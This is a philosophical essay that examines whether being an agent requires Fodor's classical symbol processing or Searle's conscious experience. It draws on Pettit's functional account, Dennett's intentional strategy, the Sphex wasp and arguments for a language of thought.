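# Does agency require classical computation or conscious experience?

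## What makes something an agent, and the two proposed extra requirements

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act. People are agents, and most philosophers would add at least some other animals, but they disagree about what else counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad sense of the word in which agency is nearly everywhere, because anything that changes something else acts on it, as acid acts on a coin. The disputed sense is narrower and covers things that do what they do because of their goals and how they take the world to be. Philosophers disagree about what a thing must be like to be an agent in this sense.

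In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes a simple robot whose one goal is to keep the glasses, cups and bottles on a table upright. Its sensors keep scanning the tabletop. When a bottle lies on its side, the robot wheels over, grips it and levers it up, adjusting its movements to the bottle's size, shape and position. Anyone watching would find it natural to say that the robot wants the bottle upright and has noticed that it isn't. Pettit counts the robot as an agent because of what it does and what it would do in other circumstances, but a sceptic will first want to know how it works inside.

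Philosophers have made two well-known proposals about what the sceptic should look for. The first, which goes back to Jerry Fodor, is a system of inner symbols that the robot processes as a classical computer does, by rules that operate on the symbols' structure. The second, which goes back to John Searle, is conscious experience, or at least the capacity for it. If either proposal is right, a machine could set bottles upright for years, or do far more impressive things, without being an agent.

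### Belief, desire and function

A belief represents how the believer takes things to be. A desire, as Lilian O'Brien roughly puts it in *Intentional agency* (2019), represents a way things could be and moves its owner to bring that about. Both are about something beyond themselves. The belief that there is milk in the fridge, for example, is about the milk and the fridge. Philosophers call this property intentionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the term entered modern philosophy with Franz Brentano in the late nineteenth century. Despite its name, intentionality has no special tie to doing things on purpose, since even a belief that it is raining has it, and nobody holds that belief intentionally.

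Functionalism is a popular account of what makes an inner state a belief or a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the doctrine that a mental state's type depends on the role the state plays in a system, not on what the state is made of. The stock example is pain. Suppose pain is whatever state bodily injury tends to cause and which tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state, and wincing. In humans, a certain kind of nerve activity may play that role. If something made of silicon plays it in a Martian, then the Martian is in pain too. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for the idea that different materials can play the same role.

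Functionalism grew partly out of the failure of behaviourism, a simpler theory whose philosophical version equated mental states with dispositions to behave. It failed because no single mental state has its own characteristic behaviour. Someone who believes it is about to rain may leave his umbrella at home because he likes singing in the rain. His behaviour also depends on his other beliefs and desires, so an account of the belief has to mention them. Functionalists therefore define mental states together, by their relations to one another, to sensory input and to behaviour.

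Some functionalists use common sense to identify the roles that define mental states. Others, the psychofunctionalists, leave that to scientific psychology, and Fodor helped found this school. A functionalist about belief can therefore hold that nothing has beliefs without a good deal of specific inner machinery, if that is what the psychology turns out to require.

Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as when you taste coffee or have a toothache. Whether functional roles can account for this is a well-known, separate dispute. The narrower question for agency is whether a system needs any such states to have goals and pursue them.

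### The functional account

In *The Reality of Group Agents* (2009), Pettit uses a functional account of agency to argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right. On this account, a system is an agent if it is disposed to promote certain purposes in accordance with its representations of its surroundings, and if it does so across a suitable range of actual and possible situations. Pettit's later book with Christian List breaks the same idea into parts. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises it, a system is an agent if and only if it has representational states, motivational states, and a capacity to process the two and act on them.

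Pursuing a purpose is not enough to make something an agent. A sunflower moves to keep facing the sun, but Pettit thinks it would be implausible to call it an agent. It adjusts to only one kind of variation, the sun's angle. The bottle robot also has a single goal, but it has to register what each scene is like and fit its movements to that. An agent doesn't have to succeed every time. Odd lighting may cause the robot to misrepresent where a bottle is, or it may represent the bottle correctly and still knock it off the table. Pettit requires only that an agent represent its surroundings and act on those representations reliably in normal circumstances, where "normal" is defined by some standard other than the system's own success.

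The functional account mentions possible situations because it is about dispositions, and a record of past behaviour, however long, is only evidence about them. If the robot had only ever encountered wine bottles, its record would look the same whether it had the goal of righting things or ran through one fixed sequence of movements that happens to suit wine bottles. The two cases would differ in what the robot would do with a mug.

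This account may count too many things as agents, a problem that Daniel Dennett, the best-known early proponent of this kind of view, also addressed. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described the "intentional strategy" for predicting a thing's behaviour. We treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those wants. He argued that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. A lectern might seem to qualify, because if we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replied that the strategy adds no new prediction here, since the lecturer already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs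 to fit.

That reply is fair, though it depends on what an observer gains from the description. Pettit instead puts three conditions on the pattern of behaviour itself.

### Three tests, a wasp and a thermostat

Systematic perturbability requires a system to register changes in its situation that bear on its purpose, and to adjust its behaviour to fit them. The lectern fails this requirement because it does nothing to get back when someone carries it into the corridor, away from the centre of the civilised world.

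The standard example of failure is a digger wasp, *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to the mouth of her burrow. She leaves it on the threshold, goes in as if to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to inspect again. She repeats this each time the cricket is moved, on one occasion forty times. (Pettit tells the story with eggs in place of the cricket.) Because having just checked the burrow makes no difference to what she does, her behaviour looks like a chain of triggers, each setting off the next, rather than an attempt to make sure the nest is safe.

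The story is poor zoology, because some wasps stop repeating the visit. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre also reported a second colony of the same species whose wasps, after two or three trials, seized the cricket and took it straight in. George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on an American species around 1900, and their wasp gave up the extra visit after four removals on one day and after seven on another. The most systematic study Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. Of her 31 wasps, twelve went through the whole procedure and repeated the visit fifteen times, ten broke the loop, five stopped looking for the prey and four dropped out for other reasons. Brockmann also thought the repetition was useful, because prey can easily get stuck in the nest if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

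None of this undermines the test, which only needs a wasp like the one in the story, but it does show how hard the test is to apply. Whether going back inside counts as a blind repeat or a sensible precaution depends on the purpose the observer ascribes to the wasp, and an observer who picks the wrong purpose will see rigidity where there is none. People with compulsions also repeat themselves, and O'Brien points out that they are still agents. She concludes that an agent needs the capacity for flexible behaviour, whether or not it uses that capacity on a given occasion.

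Contextual resilience requires the match between purposes, representations and behaviour to hold across a wide range of settings. A system that adjusts well in one narrow environment but fails outside it has at best partial agency. The requirement doesn't specify how wide the range must be, and probably can't, since even humans do badly in some settings, such as underwater. The sunflower ranks near the bottom of any scale of such resilience.

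The remaining test is variable realisation. Pettit requires that an agent's pattern of purpose and representation should not be the work of one simple mechanism. Different inner processes should be able to sustain the pattern, so that it is a fact over and above any one of them. A thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanism, say a metal strip that bends as it warms, accounts for everything it does. A person could describe a thermostat that switches the boiler on and off to keep a room at 20 degrees as wanting that temperature and acting on its view of how warm the room is, but someone who knows about the strip loses nothing by dropping the talk of wants.

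In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett describes a close parallel, which he calls a unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by many different sights and smells. Chemically, these episodes have nothing in common that they don't also share with other kinds of behaviour. They belong together because in each one the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. Describing the animal in terms of belief and desire therefore groups events that no single mechanical description would group, whereas a single mechanical description covers the thermostat's whole range of behaviour.

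Dennett declines to draw a line, finding "no magic moment" at which a true believer appears. He thinks the thermostat has a minimal representation of its world. As it gains abilities, such as seeing that occupants are shivering, inferring from geography that Winnipeg in December is cold, and shopping around for boiler fuel, its states come to be more definitely about heat and about the room it is in. Pettit's tests sound stricter, but a system can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree, so the two positions are closer than their verdicts on the thermostat suggest. The thermostat also matters little to the two extra requirements. Followers of Fodor and Searle can agree that it is not an agent, and they begin to disagree with the functional account over more sophisticated systems that easily pass every test.

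### What the tests already ask of the inside

Pettit's account already constrains the inside of an agent, because variable realisation depends on how the agent's behaviour is produced. Two boxes could behave alike in every situation while a single mechanism ran one and a rich variety of processes ran the other. To tell which was which, someone would have to look inside, or at least reason about how such a box could work. The dispute is therefore not between people who care about a system's insides and people who care only about its behaviour. The same constraint is one reason why a machine that answers everything from a giant lookup table makes trouble for functionalists as well as for their critics.

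Dennett made a similar observation about his own view. His criterion for being a believer appears shallow because it mentions only predictable behaviour, but a system cannot stay versatile for long without complex internal structure. When he imagines improving the thermostat, each new ability requires more complicated machinery. A general-purpose eye needs far more structure than a detector for shivering, and a belief that can figure in many inferences has to connect with many other states.

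These constraints are abstract, however. They limit how a system's parts can work together, but leave open whether the parts are neurons or transistors, whether they store anything like sentences, and whether the system has conscious experiences. The two proposed extra requirements, classical computation and conscious experience, are attempts to be more specific.

### The additions Pettit considers

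In the 2009 paper, Pettit asks whether his functional conditions are enough and considers three requirements a critic might add. An agent might have to be made of the right material, such as living tissue. It might need the right internal psychological pattern. Or it might have to be able to reason critically, which means stepping back from its attitudes and asking whether they are well founded.

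The requirement that an agent be made of the right material is the weakest. Functionalists have long objected that identifying mental states with types of brain state excludes creatures merely because they are built differently from us, and the same objection applies here. A Martian who bargains and keeps appointments would not count as an agent because of its chemistry. Anyone who insists on tissue needs to explain what tissue contributes, and the explanation will probably fall back on one of the other requirements, for example by saying that tissue matters because only tissue can feel.

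Critical reasoning is a more serious candidate, and O'Brien illustrates it with two cases. A cat stalking a pigeon sees a large dog nearby, feels afraid, and retreats. A child reaching for an apple sees her friend frown, thinks that the apple belongs to her friend and that taking it would be wrong, and after some thought leaves it. If the cat cannot judge that the dog is a reason to withdraw, or see that she has options, then she is moved only by fear, while the child takes something as a reason. O'Brien allows that such critical abilities could mark out a subspecies of agent, but favours a general category that includes both cat and child. That seems better, because the cat has a goal and a view of her situation, and she changes course when the situation changes. If we denied that she is an agent, we would have no word for what she shares with the child.

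The remaining addition, the right psychological pattern, contains the two requirements at issue here. The pattern might be an architecture of inner symbols (the architectural requirement) or it might involve consciousness (the phenomenal requirement). Pettit attributes these ideas to Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) and Searle's *Intentionality* (1983) in one sentence, without reconstructing their arguments. He sets the additions aside because of how people recognise agents in practice. This brief treatment is understandable in a defence of group agents, but readers can't learn from his paper how strong the case for either requirement is.

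Grouping the two requirements together also hides the fact that an argument for one doesn't support the other. An ordinary computer running a conventional program would satisfy Fodor's requirement because it manipulates structured symbols, but few people think it feels anything, as Searle's requires. An animal might have vivid experiences, and so satisfy Searle's requirement, even if it failed Fodor's because its brain stored nothing resembling a sentence.

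### Questions to keep apart

Debates about agency often slide between three questions: what an agent is, what an intentional action is, and who is morally responsible.

The move from agents to intentional actions follows what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception, which stems from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson and explains all other action in terms of intentional action. If someone turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, she alerts the burglar unintentionally, but it is still her action because she turned on the light intentionally. The standard theory adds that an action is intentional when the right beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. This may be too demanding as an account of all agency, since some simple organisms seem to act without mental representations, but as an account of one central kind of agency it leaves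 room for simpler kinds. The functional account falls between the standard theory and these simpler kinds, because it requires representations, but in a sense broad enough to include a robot that sets fallen bottles upright.

Moral responsibility requires more than agency. Young children and many animals are agents, but nobody holds them fully responsible for what they do. Harry Frankfurt held that persons differ from other agents because persons care which of their desires move them, and want to have some desires and not others. Even if it makes no sense to blame a robot, the robot may still be an agent. Blame may, for example, be fitting only for beings that can suffer or feel remorse, in which case responsibility would require conscious experience even if agency did not.

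People can also confuse what agency requires with how human agents happen to work. Every human agent has a liver, but no one infers that agency requires one. Similarly, suppose neuroscience established that human brains run on a language of thought, an inner code whose symbols combine much as words do in sentences. This would be a major discovery about people, but it would leave open whether a creature with another sort of brain could act on its own beliefs and desires. Dennett expected some version of the language of thought hypothesis to prove correct, if it was stated loosely enough, and denied only that it had to be. He thought it beyond serious doubt that human behaviour shows the pattern of belief and desire. But a person could accept this, in his view, and still doubt the further hypothesis that a matching pattern of sentence-like states in the brain produces the behaviour.

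The architectural requirement and the functional account need not conflict. If nothing could pass Pettit's tests without inner symbols, then every system that passed would have them, and the right dispositions would still be enough for agency. The two conflict only if some possible system passes the tests and lacks the symbols. The same holds for experience, but there the conflict is usually explicit, since Searle thinks that a thing could behave just as a conscious being does and have no experience. It is less clear whether Fodor's position conflicts with the functional account, because a large part of his case is that symbols explain how anything can act on beliefs and desires.

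## Fodor's case that acting on beliefs and desires takes inner symbols

Jerry Fodor wanted to explain how anything made of ordinary matter could act on its beliefs and desires, not to define agency. He proposed that it does so by processing inner symbols, roughly as a digital computer does. The architectural requirement turns this explanation into a necessary condition for agency. Whether the explanation supports that condition depends on what the symbols are and what they do.

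### What makes an architecture classical

In a classical architecture, symbols have parts, the parts and their arrangement determine what the symbols mean, and the system processes the symbols only according to their form.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* defines the conditions on parts and meaning. A system has a combinatorial syntax if it uses both simple and compound symbols, and every part of a compound is itself either simple or compound. It has a compositional semantics if a compound's meaning depends on its structure, what its parts mean and where they stand in that structure. English has both. "John ran" is a part of "John ran and Mary jumped" and helps determine what the whole sentence means. The string "ran and Mary" also occurs there, but it isn't a part in this sense because it has no meaning of its own.

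Mental operations must respond only to which symbols are present and how they are arranged, not to what they mean. Fodor called this the formality condition. *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways* (Devitt, 1991) quotes him as saying that mental processes "have access only to formal (nonsemantic) properties" of mental representations. The label "classical" appears in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which traces such models of the mind back to Turing machines and ordinary computers. The models need not copy those machines in detail, so a brain could be classical without physically resembling a computer.

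Suppose a creature wants a key. It has stored a compound symbol, "L or K", whose parts are L, which means that the shed is locked, and K, which means that the key is in the shed. It has also stored "if K, then going in gets the key".

1. The creature pushes the shed door, which swings open. Perception adds "not L" to the store.
2. One operation looks for any pair of the form "X or Y" and "not X", and adds Y. It finds "L or K" and "not L", so it adds K.
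3. Another operation looks for any pair of the form "if X, then Y" and X, and adds Y. It adds "going in gets the key".
4. A further operation matches this symbol with the creature's goal of getting the key and starts the movement. The creature goes in.

None of these operations depends on what L and K mean. The operation in step 2 would work the same way on a sentence about milk and fridges. It never leads from truths to a falsehood, because if "L or K" is true and L is false, K must be true. Logicians had shown that rules that operate on form can preserve truth, and Alan Turing had shown how a machine could follow such rules. Fodor combined these results and thought they might at last explain "how thinking could be both rational and mechanical" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jerry A. Fodor*).

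Nobody inside the creature has to read the symbols. If the creature had to represent what a symbol stood for before thinking with it, the creature would need a further code, then another code for that one, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes the usual reply to this regress objection, which is that the creature thinks in the inner code without interpreting it.

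However, if computation depends only on the form of symbols, as the formality condition requires, then what the symbols mean seems to make no difference to what the creature does. Yet we would ordinarily say that it went into the shed because its belief was about the shed rather than the garage. Fodor spent years trying to show that his view could accommodate this, but many philosophers remain unconvinced. Some of them drop the formality condition and hold that computation can be sensitive to meaning as well as form. A defender of the architectural requirement could do the same and keep the structured symbols, but would then need a new explanation of how a mechanical process preserves truth.

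### Claims that Fodor combined

The phrase "language of thought" covers several claims that a person could accept or reject separately. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), Fodor himself distinguished a representational theory of mind from a computational one.

According to the representational theory, beliefs, desires and similar attitudes are relations between an organism and its mental representations. More exactly, for belief:

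*X believes that p if and only if there is a mental representation S such that X stands in the belief relation to S, and S means that p.*

Philosophers often picture the belief relation as a "belief box". If the creature has K in its belief box, it believes that the key is inside, and if it has K in its desire box, it wants the key to be inside. The boxes stand for functional roles, which Fodor left to psychology to describe, so the theory fits well with functionalism. But the theory also requires each role to belong to an identifiable item with a meaning. That item doesn't need to have parts, so a creature with a separate, unstructured signal for each thing it could believe would satisfy the formula.

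The claim that representations are compositional excludes that creature. Fodor also claims that thinking is the kind of computation Turing described, in which mechanical rules operate on the symbols.

Philosophers and scientists have accepted different parts of this list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Harman and Wilfrid Sellars accepted something like structured mental representations without Turing-style computation. Terence Horgan and John Tienson accept structured representations and computation, but prefer a non-classical kind. Randy Gallistel and Adam King defend classical computation over structured symbols, largely from studies of animals, including how they navigate, and make no corresponding claim about belief and desire. Anyone who claims that agency requires classical computation therefore has to defend every item on the list, and Fodor's arguments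 support different items.

### The argument from considered action

In chapter 1 of *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argues that choosing, learning concepts and perceiving all require a system of inner representations. The argument about choosing bears most directly on agency. In the earlier example, the creature outside the shed could, before touching the door, try the handle, break the window or go home. Trying the handle is harmless and may work. Breaking the window will almost certainly work, but may hurt. If the creature goes home, it won't get the key. It ranks these outcomes, considers how likely each one is, and tries the handle. Fodor thought that at least some behaviour comes about this way, and he argued from this premise roughly as follows.

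1. Some organisms sometimes decide what to do by considering their situation and their options, predicting the likely consequences of each option, ranking the consequences, and choosing on the basis of the ranking and the probabilities.
2. An organism can do this only if it can represent its situation, its options, their consequences and its preferences.
3. Getting from these representations to a choice is a computation, and every computation needs a system of representations to work on.
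4. The system must share important features with a language. It must be able to represent situations that the organism has never met, and its formulas must refer to things and be true or false.
5. Some organisms that choose in this way have no natural language.
6. Therefore these organisms have an inner, language-like system of representations.

Fodor admits that people often act without reviewing their options, but Premise 1 requires only that some agents are rational some of the time.

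Fodor supports premise 2 by arguing that explanations of action mention what agents take themselves to be doing. The Reverend Spooner, famous for swapping the sounds of words, is supposed to have cried "Will nobody pat my hiccup?" We explain this by saying that he meant to ask "Will nobody pick my hat up?" but misspoke. The explanation therefore depends on how Spooner represented his own behaviour, and that representation differed from what he actually did.

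The same is true of options that an agent rejects. The broken window never happens, so it can't cause anything, yet the prospect of it helps explain why the creature tries the handle. Behaviourists wanted to explain behaviour by past and present stimuli, which left out such influences. But a representation of a broken window is an actual state of the creature, so it can be a cause. This seems to be the most persuasive step in the argument, and it doesn't depend on anything about computers.

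Premise 3 does. Fodor's slogan for it is "No representations, no computations. No computations, no model." He supports the idea that choosing is computation mainly by the lack of alternatives. He argues that the only remotely plausible theories of cognition treat it as computation, and that such theories are better than none, so we are "provisionally committed" to whatever they presuppose. He says in a note that he is only working out what follows if psychological processes are computational, not trying to demonstrate that they are.

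The language-like features in premise 4 are also more minimal than they may sound. At this stage Fodor leaves open whether the inner formulas are images, semaphore signals or sentences of Japanese. His best early evidence that their form matters comes from experiments in which people learn to sort cards. People learn to pick out the red triangles more easily than the things that are either not red or not triangles, although both tasks divide the cards into the same two groups. Participants who reported the simpler, affirmative rule typically learned faster. Fodor infers that the same rule can have different inner representations, and that the difference affects what people do. This is good evidence that form matters, but it can't show by itself that the form belonged to a deeper code, because the participants could have been putting the rule to themselves in words.

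Premise 5 is meant to close that gap. If an ape can weigh its options, it can't be doing so in English. Fodor also argues that a child who learns that "cat" means cats has to form and test a hypothesis about what the word stands for, which requires her to be able to represent cats already. Critics reply that there may be other ways to acquire concepts. Whatever the outcome of that dispute, the point about animals holds only if they really survey options rather than react flexibly to what is in front of them.

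Fodor's argument gives only limited support to the claim that agency requires a classical architecture, because it concerns considered action, and much of what agents do isn't considered. Pettit's bottle robot, for example, fits its movements to each scene without comparing the prospects of lifting the bottle and leaving it. If agency requires no more than that, the argument doesn't apply to many agents.

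Fodor himself concedes the other limit. He says he has shown at best that there is a language of computation, because thinking is something an organism does, while the processes he describes may go on in its nervous system without being things the organism itself does. This doesn't trouble him, since he holds that psychology doesn't need to distinguish actions from mere happenings, but a theory of agency does need that distinction. Trying the door handle is an action and the movements of the gut are not, even if both involve elaborate processing. It would take a further argument to show that symbols make the difference.

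### "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation"

In 1987 Fodor proposed a principle that comes closer to a condition on agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his slogan for it, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". On this principle, a belief or desire helps cause something only if a symbol with that content actually occurs in the thinker. If acting on a belief also involves being moved by it, then anything that acts on its beliefs has explicit representations.

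Fodor restricted the principle to what he called core cases. You have presumably believed for years that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but it isn't plausible that your head contained a sentence saying so before you read this one. Fodor's answer is that the belief needed no symbol because it played no part in your reasoning, but that an explicit representation has to occur when someone asks you about elephants on Jupiter and you answer.

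The principle also covers only the contents a process works on, not the rules it follows. In the shed example, the creature needs an actual symbol for "L or K", but it doesn't need a sentence stating the rule for "or", because that rule can be built into the way its machinery works. This distinction allows a reply to Dennett's example of a chess program that "thinks" it should get its queen out early, although none of its representations has that content.

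With both restrictions in place, the principle is plausible for careful reasoning but less obviously true of ordinary skilled action. A person can walk as she does because she believes the floor is solid, without the thought ever occurring to her. Fodor would have to say either that an unconscious symbol occurs or that the belief doesn't help cause her steps. He accepted symbols that thinkers can't become aware of, and so disagreed with Searle. But the main reason to posit a symbol here is the principle itself, so the case can't also be evidence for the principle.

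An explicit representation doesn't have to be structured like a sentence. A single inner light that came on whenever the key was in the shed would be explicit enough, if the creature's behaviour depended on it in the right way. So the claim that inner representations have sentence-like structure needs a separate argument.

### Productivity and systematicity

The argument starts from the range of thoughts one person can have. Ten names and five verbs such as "loves" and "hits" make 500 simple sentences (10 × 5 × 10). Joining any two of those with "or" makes 250,000 more, and if compounds can be parts of further compounds, there is no upper limit. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that human thought is productive in the same way as language. Someone who can think about John's daughter can think about John's daughter's daughter, and so on until memory or patience runs out. They conclude that the brain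 must build thoughts from parts, because a finite brain can't hold a separate symbol for each of unlimited thoughts.

One objection is that nobody has unlimited thoughts, so the infinite capacity is an idealisation and perhaps needs no explanation. A version of the argument in the 1975 book starts from a more easily observed fact, that agents work out what to do in kinds of situation they have never met before. This requires a large and flexible stock of representations, but not an infinite one.

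The argument from systematicity doesn't rely on infinity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We should expect people to be capable of both thoughts or neither if each is a compound of the same three parts, but this would be surprising if the thoughts were separate, unstructured items. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can't necessarily think that whales are mammals, because that thought has different parts.

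*Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* lays out Fodor's 1987 argument that thought is systematic. People who understand the sentence "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". To understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it standardly expresses, so people who can grasp one of these thoughts can grasp the other. This is a reasonable inference for people who speak a language, but it doesn't apply to creatures that don't. Showing that an ape's thought is systematic takes experiments, and premise 5 of the argument from considered action relies on creatures like apes.

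Inference shows a similar pattern. Someone who can infer "Emily is in Scranton" from "Emily is in Scranton and Judy is in New York" can also infer "Bill is boring" from "Bill is boring and Fred is funny". Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that we don't find minds that can do this with two or four conjuncts but not three. The classical explanation is that one mechanical operation detaches a conjunct from any representation with the form of a conjunction, whatever the conjuncts mean. The arguments from productivity and from the systematicity of thoughts support only structured representations, but this one also supports classical computation. Horgan and Tienson object that people break the rules of deductive logic more often than they would if their thinking followed rigid mechanical rules. A classicist can attribute these mistakes to limits of memory or attention, but that reply depends on whether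 those limits predict the mistakes people make.

These arguments succeed only if no explanation without inner sentences is equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson that thinkers might use inner maps instead. A map-maker can draw unlimited arrangements of cities, and can rearrange the parts of a map showing Boston north of New York to show New York north of Boston. Maps are therefore productive and systematic, but their structure is spatial and has no obvious basic units corresponding to words.

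Maps run into trouble with the shed, because no ordinary map can depict that the shed is locked *or* the key is inside. The creature could keep three maps, one for each way the sentence could be true: locked with the key inside, locked with the key elsewhere, and unlocked with the key inside. When the door opens, the creature discards the two maps with a locked door. The remaining map shows the key in the shed, so the creature goes in, just as the symbol-using creature did. But this method soon becomes unwieldy, since twenty independent yes-or-no questions produce 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. Something other than the maps also has to mark them as alternatives. Sentences therefore look like the better explanation of human thought. But a creature that dealt with only a few possibilities at a time could manage with maps, and the philosopher Elisabeth Camp has argued that an organism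 with sufficiently limited abilities could think entirely in them. If such a creature used its maps to pursue its goals, it would be hard to deny that it was an agent.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also used productivity and systematicity to argue against neural networks as models of the mind, and critics who replied challenged the classical explanation in a different way.

### Paramecia, rivers and crumpled shirts

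A theory that explains behaviour by inner representations needs some way to tell which things have them. Fodor and Pylyshyn think people differ from rivers because states that represent goals help to cause what people do, but not what rivers do. They consider the suggestion that a river fails to be a cognitive system only because it can't satisfy a wide range of goals under a wide range of conditions, and reply that this depends on how one counts goals. A river that "wants" to reach the sea also "wants" to get halfway there, then half of the remaining distance, and so on, so it can be said to have a great many goals.

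This is a good answer about rivers, but it needs a way to tell when such states are present. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, describes an objection to Fodor that without a principled line, there would be no good reason to deny representations even to paper clips. Fodor offered such a line in his 1986 paper *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations*.

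Fodor draws the line between creatures that have representations and those that don't by the properties they can respond to. Some properties, such as light intensity, are nomic, which means that things fall under laws of nature because they have them. If a single-celled paramecium swims away from bright light, a law connecting light intensity with the cell's chemistry and movement can explain this without mentioning representations. Being a crumpled shirt is not a nomic property. Crumpled shirts obey the laws of nature, but there is no law about crumpled shirts as such. Yet a person can notice that a shirt is crumpled and say so. Fodor explains this by saying that she represents the shirt as crumpled, and that laws of psychology connect this representation and her desire to comment to her remark. A creature that responds selectively to non-nomic properties therefore has representations, and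 a paramecium doesn't.

Pettit's robot would probably fall on the human side of this line. It responds to fallen bottles of many shapes and sizes, and laws of nature about fallen bottles seem no more likely than laws about crumpled shirts. But the robot detects the bottles through light on its sensors, and light has plenty of nomic properties, so a sceptic could say that it responds only to certain complicated patterns of light. The sceptic could say the same of the person looking at the shirt, since she can't notice anything about it until light reaches her eyes.

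This leads to a charge of circularity. To apply Fodor's test, we have to decide whether a creature is responding to the shirt's being crumpled or only to physical properties that crumpled shirts tend to have. If every response goes through nomic properties, we can always explain it by those properties alone. The reason to say that the creature is responding to the shirt's being crumpled seems to be that it represents the shirt as crumpled, which is what the test was supposed to establish. Silvers also argues that the distinction has counterexamples, and concludes that Fodor's arguments for it are inconclusive.

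Fodor's defenders could appeal to the pattern of the responses. Shirts crumple in endlessly different ways, in different fabrics and lighting, and a person may respond by frowning, fetching an iron or making a joke. Perhaps no manageable list of physical properties covers all these cases. If so, testing for this pattern would avoid the circularity, because we could observe the pattern without first deciding whether a representation lay behind it. But the test would closely resemble Bennett's unity condition, which already has a counterpart in the functional account. It would also show at most that a creature has representations, not that they have parts or that the creature computes with them.

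### What sort of "must" the arguments support

Fodor's claim that choosing takes a system of representations is empirical. In a note in *The Language of Thought*, he grants that it is logically possible that "angels are rational by reflex". What makes behaviour rational, as a conceptual matter, is presumably a certain fit between behaviour and belief, whatever process produces it. He claims only that something like the steps of considered choice is "empirically necessary" for "sublunary creatures", meaning those on Earth. He calls the model a schematic psychological theory.

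Such angels would be agents on the functional account, as long as their reflexes kept their behaviour in line with their beliefs and goals across enough possible situations. The architectural requirement denies that a being's behaviour could fit its beliefs without the inner process of choosing, but Fodor's note allows for such a being.

The later arguments are stronger, but they still don't show that every possible agent needs inner symbols. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that thought is systematic as a matter of psychological law, and that a good theory must explain why the law holds. A psychological law covers minds that don't exist yet, such as those of future children, but it need not cover every possible being with goals and representations. The argument is also an inference to the best explanation of the minds we know, so a better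 explanation could overturn it.

A defender of the architectural requirement could try to close the gap by comparing belief with water. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and many philosophers conclude that nothing else could be water, however similar. Psychologists might likewise discover that belief is a relation to inner sentences, in which case the angels never had beliefs. This fits Fodor's view that science should determine which functional roles define mental states. But the comparison works only if "belief" refers to whatever mechanism lies behind human behaviour, as "water" refers to a substance. If "belief" refers to a role that different mechanisms can fill, psychologists would have discovered only how humans fill it. Functionalists, including Fodor, hold that different mechanisms can fill the role of pain.

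Georges Rey, in *A Not "Merely Empirical" Argument for a Language of Thought*, tries to reach a stronger conclusion from weaker assumptions. He starts from the claim that some beings, oneself for instance, are capable of rational thought, including simple logic. Such a being must be able to pass from one thought to another because of the thoughts' logical properties. Those properties depend partly on how the thoughts are built up from parts, so the parts must exist in the thinker and be able to affect what it thinks next. Rey draws on Donald Davidson's point that someone acts for a reason only if the reason causes the action in the right way. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and this thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. Likewise, someone who has merely memorised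 the lines of a proof may state the premises and then the conclusion without having reasoned from one to the other.

If Rey is right, anything that truly reasons from "L or K" and "not L" to K must have structured thoughts, and this holds for every possible logical reasoner. It would hold for every possible agent only if all agents reason logically, which the cat that retreats from a dog may never do. Rey's conclusion is also weaker than the claim that reasoners need a classical architecture. He thinks a language of thought is compatible with images, massive parallel processing and much else that critics of the classical view have proposed, as long as the thinker also has structured thoughts available.

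## How much inner structure an agent needs

If only logical reasoners need structured thoughts, other agents may need less inner structure. Daniel Dennett's chess program seems to act on an attitude it has no symbol for, and a creature that steered by inner maps might have beliefs without inner sentences. But Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine suggests that agents need some inner structure, because it behaves perfectly and yet seems to have no thoughts.

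### The chess program

In a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett described a chess program designer who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program contained many levels of explicit representation, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early". Dennett saw no reason to expect a more direct relation between human beliefs and the processes that psychologists describe.

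Such a tendency could arise if the program scores positions partly by how many squares its pieces can move to. The queen has no moves at the start of a game, but it can reach up to 27 squares from the middle of an open board. Bringing it out therefore raises the score, even though no programmer wrote a rule about queens.

Fodor can reply by distinguishing the contents a process works on, which need symbols, from the rules it follows, which don't. The chess program has explicit symbols for the position of each piece, and its moves depend on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a rule would need its own symbol only if the program consulted it, and the program never consults a rule about getting its queen out.

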